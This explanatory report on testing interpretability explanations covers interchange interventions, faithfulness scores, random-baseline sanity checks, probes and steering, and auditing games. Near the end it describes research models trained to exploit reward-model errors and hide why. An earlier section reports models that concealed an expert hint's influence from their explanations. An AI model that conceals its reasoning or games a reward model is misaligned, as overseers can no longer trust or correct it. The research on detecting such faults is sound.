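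In a good interchange test, rival explanations predict different answers. Mueller and colleagues tested whether a model's state represented the position of the right answer to a multiple-choice question or its letter, by copying in the state from another question where both were different. Suppose the model faces a question with options A to D, where D is right, and the copied state comes from a question with options P to S, where Q, the second option, is right. The model should then answer B if the state represents position, and Q if it represents the letter. If the second question had also used the letters A to D, both hypotheses would have predicted B.

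The bank could do the same with age and income. It could copy the age state from a message by a 35-year-old who also lives on £14,000 into the pensioner's message. The assistant should then consider the loan if age caused the refusal, and still refuse if income did. Copying the state from a rich 35-year-old's message would be a worse test, because a state labelled "age" might also carry information about income.

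In a related test, *causal scrubbing*, the researcher makes swaps that the explanation predicts will have no effect. If only age matters, the model should still refuse when the bank replaces the activations for income with those from other 71-year-olds' messages. This tests what the explanation leaves out as well as what it includes. An explanation that wrongly ignored income would fail when the replacement activations came from a wealthy customer's message.

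### Predicting the next answer

All of these tests require access to the model's weights. Without it, the bank can still test whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. If the assistant says the customer's income was too low, an observer would expect the assistant to accept a 71-year-old with £60,000 a year and turn down a 35-year-old with £14,000. If the real reason was age, both predictions would be wrong.

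Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this test in February 2026 to the explanations that 18 models gave of their own answers. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The questions came from seven public datasets, which the researchers turned into short descriptions with two possible answers. Some asked whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee was about to quit, and others were moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. For each pair of questions, the procedure was:

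1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar question that differs in at most two details, such as the patient's age and blood pressure. It comes from the same dataset, so the combination of details is realistic.
3. Five other models predict the first model's answer to the similar question, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the similar question, and the researchers score the predictions.

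They measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

*gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)*

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The gain is zero if the explanation is useless and negative if it is misleading.

Over 7,000 pairs of questions, every model's explanations helped on average. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, equivalent to about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. Gains varied by subject, from 6% on the moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

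Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a preference for not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model's explanations of itself contain information that another model's explanations lack. They replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The average gain fell for all five families, including from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5 and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. They take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge.

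The drop seems real, but it is small. Explanations from models with no access to the original model's computation still gave roughly nine-tenths of the gain. Most of what made the explanations useful was therefore information a capable model could produce without that access, such as that high blood pressure makes heart disease more likely. A good score on this test is weak evidence that an explanation matches the computation.

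A bad score is more informative, because an explanation that leads every reader to the wrong prediction is a poor guide to the model, whatever happened inside it. But some errors are unavoidable, because models don't always give the same answer twice. For Qwen3-32B, even an observer who always predicted the model's most common answer would have scored a gain of 77.8%, not 100%. The study also covered ordinary questions on which the models had no obvious reason to hide their reasoning.

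The bank could run a version of this test on its own assistant using only the public interface. It would need to choose the follow-up messages before looking at the answers. It would learn whether the explanation predicts refusals, but not which circuit produces them.

### What a shared benchmark measures

When each research group chooses its own tasks, scores and ablations, it is hard to tell whether a new method is better than the old ones. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, standardizes these choices. It includes public leaderboards and private test questions. One part tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for finding the state that represents a particular variable.

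Both parts use four tasks:

- completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to"
- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits
- answering multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt
- answering school science questions

The part on variables also tests whether methods can separate a city's country, continent and language. The models are Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small. Each question has a fixed counterpart for patching.

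For circuits, the benchmark measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. One of its scores is the average distance between faithfulness and 1, so 0 is best. Circuits chosen at random scored about 0.7. The best method overall was a version of EAP-IG, which scored between 0.00 and 0.22 depending on the model and task. It uses how sensitive the output is to small changes to estimate the effect of patching each connection, and it does this for all connections at once.

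Actually patching each connection didn't always give better circuits than estimating the effect of doing so. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because removing connections one at a time doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing many at once. Arora and colleagues have since found that RelP does better on the benchmark than the other methods of this kind.

Among the methods for finding variables, *distributed alignment search* did best. It learns directions in the activations that make interchange interventions succeed on training examples. This gives it an advantage, because the researcher tells it which variable to look for and trains it on the benchmark's own measure of success. SAE features, which are not trained for a particular variable, were generally no better than neurons. For isolating a city's country in Llama, the success rates averaged across layers were 58% for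 distributed alignment search, 53% for neurons and 50% for SAE features.

An open competition in 2025 improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that entrants found better circuits by combining several methods, or by discarding connections that were helpful in some samples and harmful in others. No method was best on every measure, and only four teams took part.

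One team used more flexible, non-linear versions of distributed alignment search to raise the success rate for a city's country in Llama to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that a method this flexible might itself learn the variable and then appear to find it in a model that doesn't use it. A higher benchmark score therefore doesn't always mean a better explanation.

The benchmark leaves out much of what the bank cares about. Its largest model has 8 billion parameters, and the answers are names, numbers and letters. No task involves a refusal, a long document or a conversation. For the part on variables, Mueller and colleagues also removed every example the model got wrong, although people mostly want explanations when something has gone wrong. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether a person can understand a circuit or how long each method takes to run.

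These gaps are hard to fill because patching needs pairs of inputs that differ in exactly the right way. *CircuitKIT* identifies building such pairs as the practical bottleneck that has kept circuit research largely on the same few tasks. Researchers can easily make a pair by swapping the names Mary and John, but a complaint about a refused loan has no ready-made counterpart.

### Five dimensions of evidence

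In November 2026, Barez and colleagues proposed a broader framework for testing every method on five dimensions. They object that researchers often report a method's successes on selected examples without reporting its failures or comparing it with simple baselines.

| Dimension | What it asks | How the bank might test it |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the measured effects? | Suppress each feature and compare the change with the score that the tool gave it |
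| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? | Count the refusals on which suppressing the age circuit has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Reword the messages, and retrain the tool from different random numbers |
| Causal validity | Is the circuit necessary, sufficient and specific? | Remove it, run it alone, and check unrelated queries |
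| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Ask staff to predict new answers with and without it |

"Completeness" here means how much the explanation covers, so higher is better, unlike in the score that Arora and colleagues use.

The framework makes it easier to notice which evidence is missing. The Dallas experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku gives good evidence of causal validity but little evidence of stability, since it covered only one sentence. Barez and colleagues don't set a pass mark for any dimension, and they acknowledge that thresholds may lack a theoretical basis. Running all the tests is expensive, especially the human studies.

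### Predicting the effect before intervening

A stricter definition came in August 2026 from Guide Labs, a company that builds language models designed to be interpretable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an explanation faithful if it meets two conditions. Under *agreement*, the explanation has to predict the size of an intervention's effect before anyone carries it out:

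*|observed change − predicted change| ≤ a tolerance set in advance*

If an explanation is that age contributes 2.0 to the assistant's preference for refusing, removing age should lower that preference by about 2.0. A drop of 0.3 would count against the explanation, even though the direction is right. Most of the interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku tested only the direction of the effect.

*Validity* requires the intervention to put the model in a state its training prepared it for. Otherwise the result may reflect how the model responds to unfamiliar states. Steering with the Golden Gate Bridge feature far above its normal range would fail this condition. Patching does better because each copied value comes from a real input, but the combination of values may still be new to the model.

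Guide Labs stands to gain from a strict standard, because its own model, Steerling-8B, meets both conditions by design for certain interventions, whereas developers of ordinary models don't train them for ablation. The conditions are still reasonable. An auditor could test any model for agreement today, and could at least report how far an intervention moved the activations outside their normal range.

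Madsen and colleagues also distinguish between what an internal variable does and whether its label is accurate. In their example, a variable labelled "sports" also contains hidden information about gender. An explanation could predict exactly what happens when someone changes the variable and still mislead readers about what it represents. If the bank found that a "low income" feature caused the refusal, it would have to check that the feature didn't also respond to age.

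### What result would prove the explanation wrong?

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, published in September, starts from four claims that are easy to confuse: that information is present in a model, that a method attributes the behaviour to it, that changing it changes the output, and that the model really uses it. None of the first three establishes the last. The paper pairs each common kind of evidence with a control that could defeat it:

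- If a few components seem to carry an effect, the researcher compares them with others of the same type, in the same layer and of similar general importance.
- If patching in a state changes the output, the researcher also patches in a state that carries different information. The output should change differently.
- If changing a direction changes the output, the researcher fits another direction in exactly the same way, but with the labels scrambled. The scrambled version should have much less effect.

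Eftekharizadeh tried these controls on a case where the cause of the model's answer was known. Models received multiple-choice questions with a note that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. In three open models, the note raised the rate of giving that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their choice, the models hardly ever mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh investigated whether the note still influenced the computation behind the explanation.

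In the strongest case, a direction in the activations almost perfectly identified which answer the note had named. Changing the activations along this direction had a clear effect, larger than that of a comparable random direction. Many papers would have stopped at that comparison, but a direction fitted with scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the same effect, so most of the effect didn't depend on what the note had said.

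This didn't prove that the note had no influence. Eftekharizadeh counts a failed control as "not established", because the influence could run through a part of the model that the test didn't reach. In a fourth model, one test passed, but the real and control interventions had changed the activations by different amounts, which weakens the result.

The paper also requires researchers to choose the layer before seeing which one works, and to use the final test data only once. Otherwise they could keep searching until something succeeds by luck. By this standard, the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku are somewhat weaker evidence, because the researchers usually reported the layer at which an intervention worked best.

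Ayonrinde and Jaburi even make falsifiability part of their definition of mechanistic interpretability. Under that definition, the bank would have to write down, before any experiment, which result would make it give up the age explanation.

### How much evidence does each claim need?

Showing that a feature is present is much easier than showing what role it plays in an answer, and a claim to have found the answer's whole cause needs the most evidence.

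| Claim | Least evidence needed | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| "This feature is present": the model represented the customer's age | A detector recognises age in new texts, and does so much better than one trained on scrambled labels | The scrambled version does about as well |
| "This caused the answer": age led to this refusal | In the original model, replacing only the age state changes this answer as predicted, while a control change of the same size doesn't | The refusal survives, or the control has a similar effect |
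| "This usually causes such answers": age drives refusals in general | The same replacement works on a representative sample of real messages, with the failures reported | It works only on selected or similar messages |
| "This is the whole cause": nothing but age mattered | In addition to the evidence that age caused this refusal, the age circuit alone reproduces it, the rest of the model doesn't, and swapping other details such as income has no effect | The circuit alone falls well short, or another route still produces the refusal |

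## How can a wrong explanation pass the tests?

Suppose a tool finds an "age" circuit in the bank's assistant. The circuit's features have sensible labels, its faithfulness score is good, and patching it changes the refusal. The age explanation could still be wrong, because researchers have seen misleading explanations pass each of these checks.

### Readable structure where nothing was learned

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. A scan measures so many spots that some will appear to respond by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

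In December 2025, Méloux and colleagues argued that interpretability methods can produce false positives, much like the brain scan analysis that found apparent activity in a dead salmon. They replaced the weights of BERT, an older language model, with random numbers and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. A probe trained on the activations still distinguished positive sentences from negative ones better than chance. The randomised network had learned nothing about sentiment, but its layers preserved some information about the input words, which the probe learned to use.

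A correction for chance matches doesn't solve this, because the information really is in the activations. The researchers instead propose running the same analysis on many randomised copies of the model:

*p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the real model) ÷ (1 + number of random copies)*

If none of 100 random copies matches the real model, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If 30 do, p is 31/101, or about 0.31, and the finding is little evidence that the model learned anything relevant.

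Every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. In a test on parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from them. Some results do pass this comparison clearly. In a third test, probes used the representations of place names in Pythia-160m, a small open model, to predict the places' coordinates, and the model's final layers clearly beat randomised ones.

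Failing the comparison means that the information could have come straight from the input, not that the layer lacks it. A probe for age in the bank's assistant would have this problem, since the customer wrote that she was 71.

SAEs can also produce readable features from random networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. A language model labelled 100 features per SAE, then used each label to judge whether the words highlighted in a text activated the feature.

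For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random list of numbers every time it appeared. So a network that represents each word consistently can get good label scores without having learned anything.

In the randomised models, features in every layer tended to respond to one or a few words, such as "trainers" or "papers", whereas in the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that the usual scores don't capture this difference, not that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

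Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the SAE and left the model alone. On two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, they fixed either the features' directions or the patterns that activate them at random values, or let the directions move only a little during training. The partly random SAEs did almost as well as ordinary ones:

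| Test | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Labels predict which texts activate a feature | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| A few features suffice to detect a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing features changes one fact and leaves others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This is weaker evidence against SAEs than it looks, because the closest matches came mostly from the version whose directions could move during training. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, so training could still determine up to 36% of its squared length. When the directions were fixed, the score for editing facts dropped to between 0.57 and 0.62. The results are better evidence against the tests than against SAEs, and Korznikov and colleagues present them that way.

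Their other experiment, which is harder to dismiss, trained four types of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. All four explained 71% of the variance, slightly more than the 65% that Anthropic reported as a minimum for Claude 3 Sonnet. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common, so an auditor could easily miss a rare feature even with an SAE that explains most of the variance.

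### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even in a trained network, thousands of different explanations can each fit perfectly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs was 1. A network could compute this in several ways, such as "at least one, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

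The researchers found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly on its own. On average, about 536 ways of assigning logical steps to a circuit's neurons were consistent with the activations. The researchers also tested two candidate procedures with interchange interventions, a stricter test. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network's neurons.

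These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because two explanations count as incompatible even if they only place the same procedure in different neurons. The location would hardly matter to the bank, but the procedure would, and explanations with different procedures also passed the tests.

It is hard to predict how many circuit interpretations a language model would have, because size and number of tasks had opposite effects in small networks. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, but it fell when the researchers trained a network on several tasks at once, at least up to four tasks. A language model is vastly larger than these networks and also performs vastly more tasks. In a somewhat bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

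The dead-salmon paper gives a simple example of how such ties arise and how to break them. In a version adapted to the bank, the assistant has two internal switches, A and B. Both turn on when a customer is over 70, and the assistant refuses if either is on.

1. With B removed, the assistant still refuses a 71-year-old because of A, so A alone is a perfect circuit.
2. With A removed, it still refuses because of B, so B alone is a perfect circuit too. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two are the same size.
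3. The researcher now takes a message from a 35-year-old and turns on A. The assistant refuses. The explanation that only B matters predicted that it would not.
4. Turning on B instead rules out the explanation that only A matters. Only the circuit with both switches predicts all the results.

The right intervention can therefore settle the question. In a large model, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

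A researcher who finds a circuit that passes the tests therefore can't assume that it is the only explanation that fits. Méloux and colleagues note that this may not matter to people who only want to predict or control a model. It would matter a great deal if two circuits both fit, but one showed the model relying on age and the other on income. The dead-salmon paper recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit. In this case, the bank would have to tell the customer that the evidence doesn't show which of the two is correct.

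### One circuit, several scores

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examined what was then the most studied circuit in any language model. The circuit helps GPT-2 Small finish a sentence with the right name, in the task about Mary and John that is also in the MIB benchmark. The researchers who discovered the circuit had reported that it recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name.

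Miller and colleagues varied details that seem minor. They removed connections instead of whole parts, replaced activations with those from another sentence instead of an average, or ablated at every word instead of selected ones. Depending on the version, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

The made-up numbers below show how this can happen with the bank's age circuit. As before, each entry is the assistant's preference for "cannot" over "can", except in the last column, which gives the share of that preference the circuit recovers.

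| What replaces the rest of the model | Full model | Everything ablated | Circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations from a 35-year-old's loan request | 4.0 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 2.8/3.5 = 0.8 |
| Zeros | 4.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 1.6/4.0 = 0.4 |

In the first row, the rest of the model still represents a loan request, so the circuit only has to supply the customer's age. In the second row, the loan request is gone too, and a circuit that handles only age can't restore it. Both scores are valid, but the first measures how well the circuit explains the effect of age on a loan request, while the second measures how well it handles the whole task.

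Miller and colleagues confirmed this in tiny hand-built models whose true circuits are known. One connection carried only the positions of the words, which are the same for every input. The connection counts as part of the circuit when it is tested by zeroing, which destroys that information, but not when it is tested by patching in its value from another input, which changes nothing. Three automatic search methods seemed to make errors when the answer key was based on zeroing, but all three were perfect once the key was based on the same kind of ablation as the search.

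An average score can also hide how badly a circuit does on individual inputs. Scores for the GPT-2 circuit varied widely between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. The result also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the full model gives preferences of 4 and 1 on two messages, and the circuit alone gives 2 on both. The circuit's scores are 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Averaging the preferences before dividing gives 2/2.5, or 80%, which makes the circuit look good although it is far off on both messages.

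Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers describe the ablation precisely, choose one that fits the claim, and report the worst cases as well as the average. Without those details, the bank can learn very little from a score of 0.8.

### Switching on an unused pathway

An intervention can also change the answer in exactly the predicted way without touching the mechanism that normally produces it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that simply outputs the number it receives. It has three hidden units:

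- The first copies the input but isn't connected to the output.
- The second is always zero, but the network would add twice its value to the output.
- The third copies the input and passes it on.

An input of 3 gives hidden values of (3, 0, 3) and an output of 2 × 0 + 3 = 3. An input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Suppose a researcher thinks the network stores its input in a direction that combines the first two units equally, and patches that direction from the second run into the first. The two runs differ along this direction only because the first unit differs, but the patch spreads the change over both units. The hidden values become (4, 1, 3), and the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5.

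The network behaves as if its input had been 5, so the researcher's explanation passes the test. But the explanation is wrong, because the third unit carries the input and the second does nothing unless someone interferes with it.

The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small, on the task with the two names. Distributed alignment search, which did best at finding variables on the MIB benchmark, found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to represent the order of the names. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Patching the whole layer, which includes that direction, increased the preference by 8%.

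Makelov and colleagues then removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output. This takes little compute and should barely change the effect of a genuine direction, but here the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. A direction they found in the running sum between layers kept most of its effect, which was 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after it. An effect above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

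They expect the illusion to be common inside MLPs. The layer in GPT-2 Small compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions inside it have no effect on the output, and any of them could act as the first unit.

Wu and colleagues, whose work relied on the same search method, replied in 2024. According to Méloux and colleagues, one of their arguments was that such an explanation is still useful because it lets people predict and manipulate the model. Makelov and colleagues concede that in their toy network, the distinction between the illusory direction and the real one depends partly on how the network is described. Rotating the hidden layer's axes puts the illusory direction in the place of the real one. They think the distinction holds in a real model, because there the rotation would have to mix separate components.

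The reply is fair if the aim is to control a model. But the bank wants to know what caused a refusal it has already sent, and a pathway that was inactive at the time can't have caused it.

### Labels that fit the wrong thing

A narrower flaw of automatic label scores is that an inaccurate label can score well. In the version that Korznikov and colleagues used, GPT-4o-mini wrote a label from up to 15 texts that strongly activated a feature, then used the label to sort 100 other texts, half of which activated the feature and half of which were random. The two halves can be easy to tell apart because random texts usually have little in common with the ones that activate the feature.

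Heap and colleagues found a feature in a randomised network that was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The automatic label described nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Someone who read only this label might wrongly think that the randomised network had a concept of authority.

Goodfire's 95% accuracy for its descriptions of Qwen's neurons also came from a comparison with random text, so the same caution applies. The figure would be more convincing alongside the score for a randomised Qwen.

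These scores also can't distinguish between similar-looking features, such as Anthropic's two "green" features. If labels are to be used in explanations, a test would have to check whether each label predicts the effect of suppressing its feature.

### Showing only the best cases

Korznikov and colleagues also looked at the best features from their partly random SAEs. One responded to "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", and another to expressions about future events and deadlines. Because even partly random SAEs can produce features this striking, a selection of striking features is weak evidence for a method. A random sample that includes the failures is much better evidence.

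A wrong explanation can also pass if researchers try different methods, layers and intervention strengths until something works. Eftekharizadeh guarded against this by using the final test data only once, ruling out replacing a method that failed the final test, and reporting all three methods, including two abandoned during development.

Reporting a method's success rate also helps. Anthropic estimated that circuit tracing gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts. Without that estimate, readers could easily have assumed that the published cases were typical.

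### Do these problems affect large models?

Most of the evidence comes from models much smaller than the ones companies sell.

| Problem | Where researchers have shown it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Features with similar labels have different effects | Claude Haiku 4.5, a production model | Intervene on each feature |
| Random models or partly random SAEs score well | Open models with up to 8 billion parameters | Repeat the analysis with random weights |
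| A direction fitted to scrambled labels has most of the effect | Open models with up to 8 billion parameters | Report only the effect beyond the scrambled version's |
| The ablation method changes the score | GPT-2 Small and tiny hand-built models | Report several methods and the spread |
| Patching activates an unused pathway | GPT-2 Small | Remove the part that can't reach the output |
| Many incompatible circuits fit perfectly | Networks with a few neurons per layer | Add interventions that separate them, or report them all |

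The lack of demonstrations on large models is only slightly reassuring, because nobody can list every circuit in a language model to repeat the count of 85. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should have to show it, which seems right. For label scores, the problem was worse at scale. Heap and colleagues found a clearer gap between trained and random networks in their smallest models than in their largest.

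Some recent papers apply these controls. Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a random set of parts and checked whether two search methods agreed. In the test with the hidden reward for even numbers, Anthropic checked its edit of Claude Opus 4.6 against an edit in a random direction. A random direction is a less strict control than the scrambled labels Eftekharizadeh used.

Expense is a weak reason to skip these controls. According to the dead-salmon paper, several of them, including shuffling the labels, randomising a single block of layers and rotating the activations at random, don't require retraining the model. Twenty random versions are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05. A developer could run these checks on a production model before publishing an explanation of it.

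## Do these methods find more than simpler ones do?

An explanation could pass all of these controls even if the bank could have learned as much by rereading the customer's message. Methods such as natural language autoencoders take a lot of computing power, so they are worth using only if they outperform simpler alternatives. The bank can read what the model writes, including its chain of thought, question the model, or give it new instructions. If it has the weights, it can also train a probe, which looks inside the model but takes very little computing power.

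### How a linear probe works

A *linear probe* is a classifier that detects one property from a weighted sum of the entries in an activation:

*score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b*

*probability that the property is present = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))*

Each *x* is an entry of the activation, each *w* is a learned weight, and *b* is a learned constant. Training uses activations from texts that already have labels, and adjusts the weights and the constant to make this loss small on average:

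*loss = −ln(probability the probe gave to the correct label)*

In the toy model from the section on SAEs, the first entry of each activation tracked old age and the second tracked loan applications. Suppose that training on messages labelled by the customer's age gives weights of 2 and 0 and a constant of −3. The pensioner's message has the activation (3, 4), so its score is 2 × 3 + 0 × 4 − 3 = 3, which gives a probability of 0.95 that she is elderly. A loan application with no sign of age, (0, 5), scores −3, which gives a probability of 0.05. The loss on the pensioner's message is 0.05 if its label is "elderly", but it would be about 3 if the label were "not elderly", and training would then shift the weights.

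The SAE's "elderly person" feature was at zero on this message because the "elderly loan applicant" feature had absorbed it. The probe avoids that problem because its labels specify which distinction to learn, but someone has to know what to look for and collect examples of it. A probe also shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs were useful in practice by comparing them with the standard method on a task that people care about. The team had put a lot of work into SAEs, including a large public set for Google's Gemma 2 models.

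The task was to detect harmful intent in messages to Gemma 2 9B, even when the user had added a *jailbreak*, text designed to get around a model's safeguards. The 4,046 training messages included four jailbreaks, as well as harmless messages that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The main test used 3,850 messages from other datasets, with two new jailbreaks and new kinds of harmless messages that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capitals.

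The researchers expected SAEs to do better on these unfamiliar messages, because a probe limited to a few readable features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

The team scored each method by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful message gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and 1 is perfect. The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training messages and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature couldn't properly separate even the training messages. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new jailbreaks, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap between the two probes.

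Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on an SAE's reconstruction of the activations, its AUROC on the unfamiliar messages dropped by about 0.04 to 0.05. The model may also have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no feature for it. The researchers couldn't tell how much each contributed.

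SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. In an early version of the experiment, a feature for question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless messages, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed this before the final comparison, which presumably helped the ordinary probe too, so the results somewhat understate what SAEs contributed. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simple methods when looking for such flaws. They also added SAE probes to a toolbox of ordinary classifiers. The SAE probes did best on some datasets, but no toolbox that included them consistently beat one without them.

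Smith and colleagues made basic SAE research a lower priority because of results from several groups, rather than one bad result. The groups had tried different tasks, and clear wins over a decent baseline were rare and mostly in contrived settings. That is a fair reason to doubt SAEs as detectors, but a weaker reason to doubt them when nobody knows what to detect, since a probe can't be trained for those cases at all.

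### Steering against prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on two tasks: detecting a concept in a text and making a model work the concept into its replies. The tests used two sizes of Gemma 2, at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the labels of SAE features. A language model wrote most of the 144 training examples per concept for the methods that need labelled data.

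To score the steering, a judge model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The researchers combined the ratings as follows:

*steering score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)*

Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give a score of 1.5. If any of the three ratings is zero, the score is zero, so a model gets no credit for talking about the Golden Gate Bridge regardless of what the user asks.

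| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not applicable |

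In the prompting row, a language model detected the concept by reading the text, and steering consisted of an instruction to include the concept. Counting words, which needs no access to any model, was far better than SAE features at detection. The test slightly favours word counting, because texts that a language model writes to order tend to contain words that reveal the concept.

Poor labels explain much of the SAEs' weakness at detection. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose a feature, instead of relying on the existing label, the AUROC rose to 0.917, but the steering score did not improve, at 0.157. The linear probe was nearly the best detector but one of the worst methods for steering. A direction that reliably detects a concept may therefore have little influence on what the model writes, as was the case with one of Anthropic's two "green" features.

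Prompting had an advantage because Google had trained these models to follow instructions. Steering and prompting are also alternatives only if the aim is to change what a model does. If the bank wants its assistant to mention fees more often, it should write an instruction. Writing one won't show the bank why the assistant turned down the pensioner, but suppressing a feature might.

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen offered a partial defence of SAEs in *Steering LLMs?*. They suspected that the labels were at fault, so they labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts by topic, instead of having a language model write the labels. For each tag, they looked for a feature that was active in posts with that tag and inactive in the others. They kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each feature, as Wu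 and colleagues had done for each concept.

With tags from several of the forums, SAE steering of Gemma 2 9B came close to the LoRA scores in AxBench, which were about 0.6 for this model, while the SAEs in AxBench had scored below 0.2. Prompting still scored higher, and it also did better with the simpler labels. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production.

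Jørgensen and Hansen's result matters more for explanation than for control. The SAE features scored nearly as high as prompting on whether the concept appeared in the reply. They had matched labels to features by where the features were active, yet the labels correctly predicted what the features would do when turned up. Filtering features by their effect on the output made only a modest difference.

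So some SAE features have labels that can be trusted in both directions. This can't be assumed of a typical feature, because the study kept only the best matches on fairly popular topics. The method also needs a large collection of labelled text, and the main attraction of SAEs was that they didn't need one.

### Finding a fault that someone planted

Internal methods should have a better chance when nobody knows what is wrong with a model. Researchers test this with *auditing games*. One group trains a hidden fault into a model, and another group has to find it without being told what it is. The organisers know the right answer, so they can measure success directly.

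In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game. They trained a model to exploit errors in a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the process. The training text included made-up documents about an Oxford study of 52 things that reward models supposedly prefer, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide why.

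*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors discovered the model's hidden objective in the exercise that Goyal and colleagues cite. The team that failed could use only the public interface. Four teams are too few to show much, and the successful teams could search the training data as well as the model's internals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the data was crucial.

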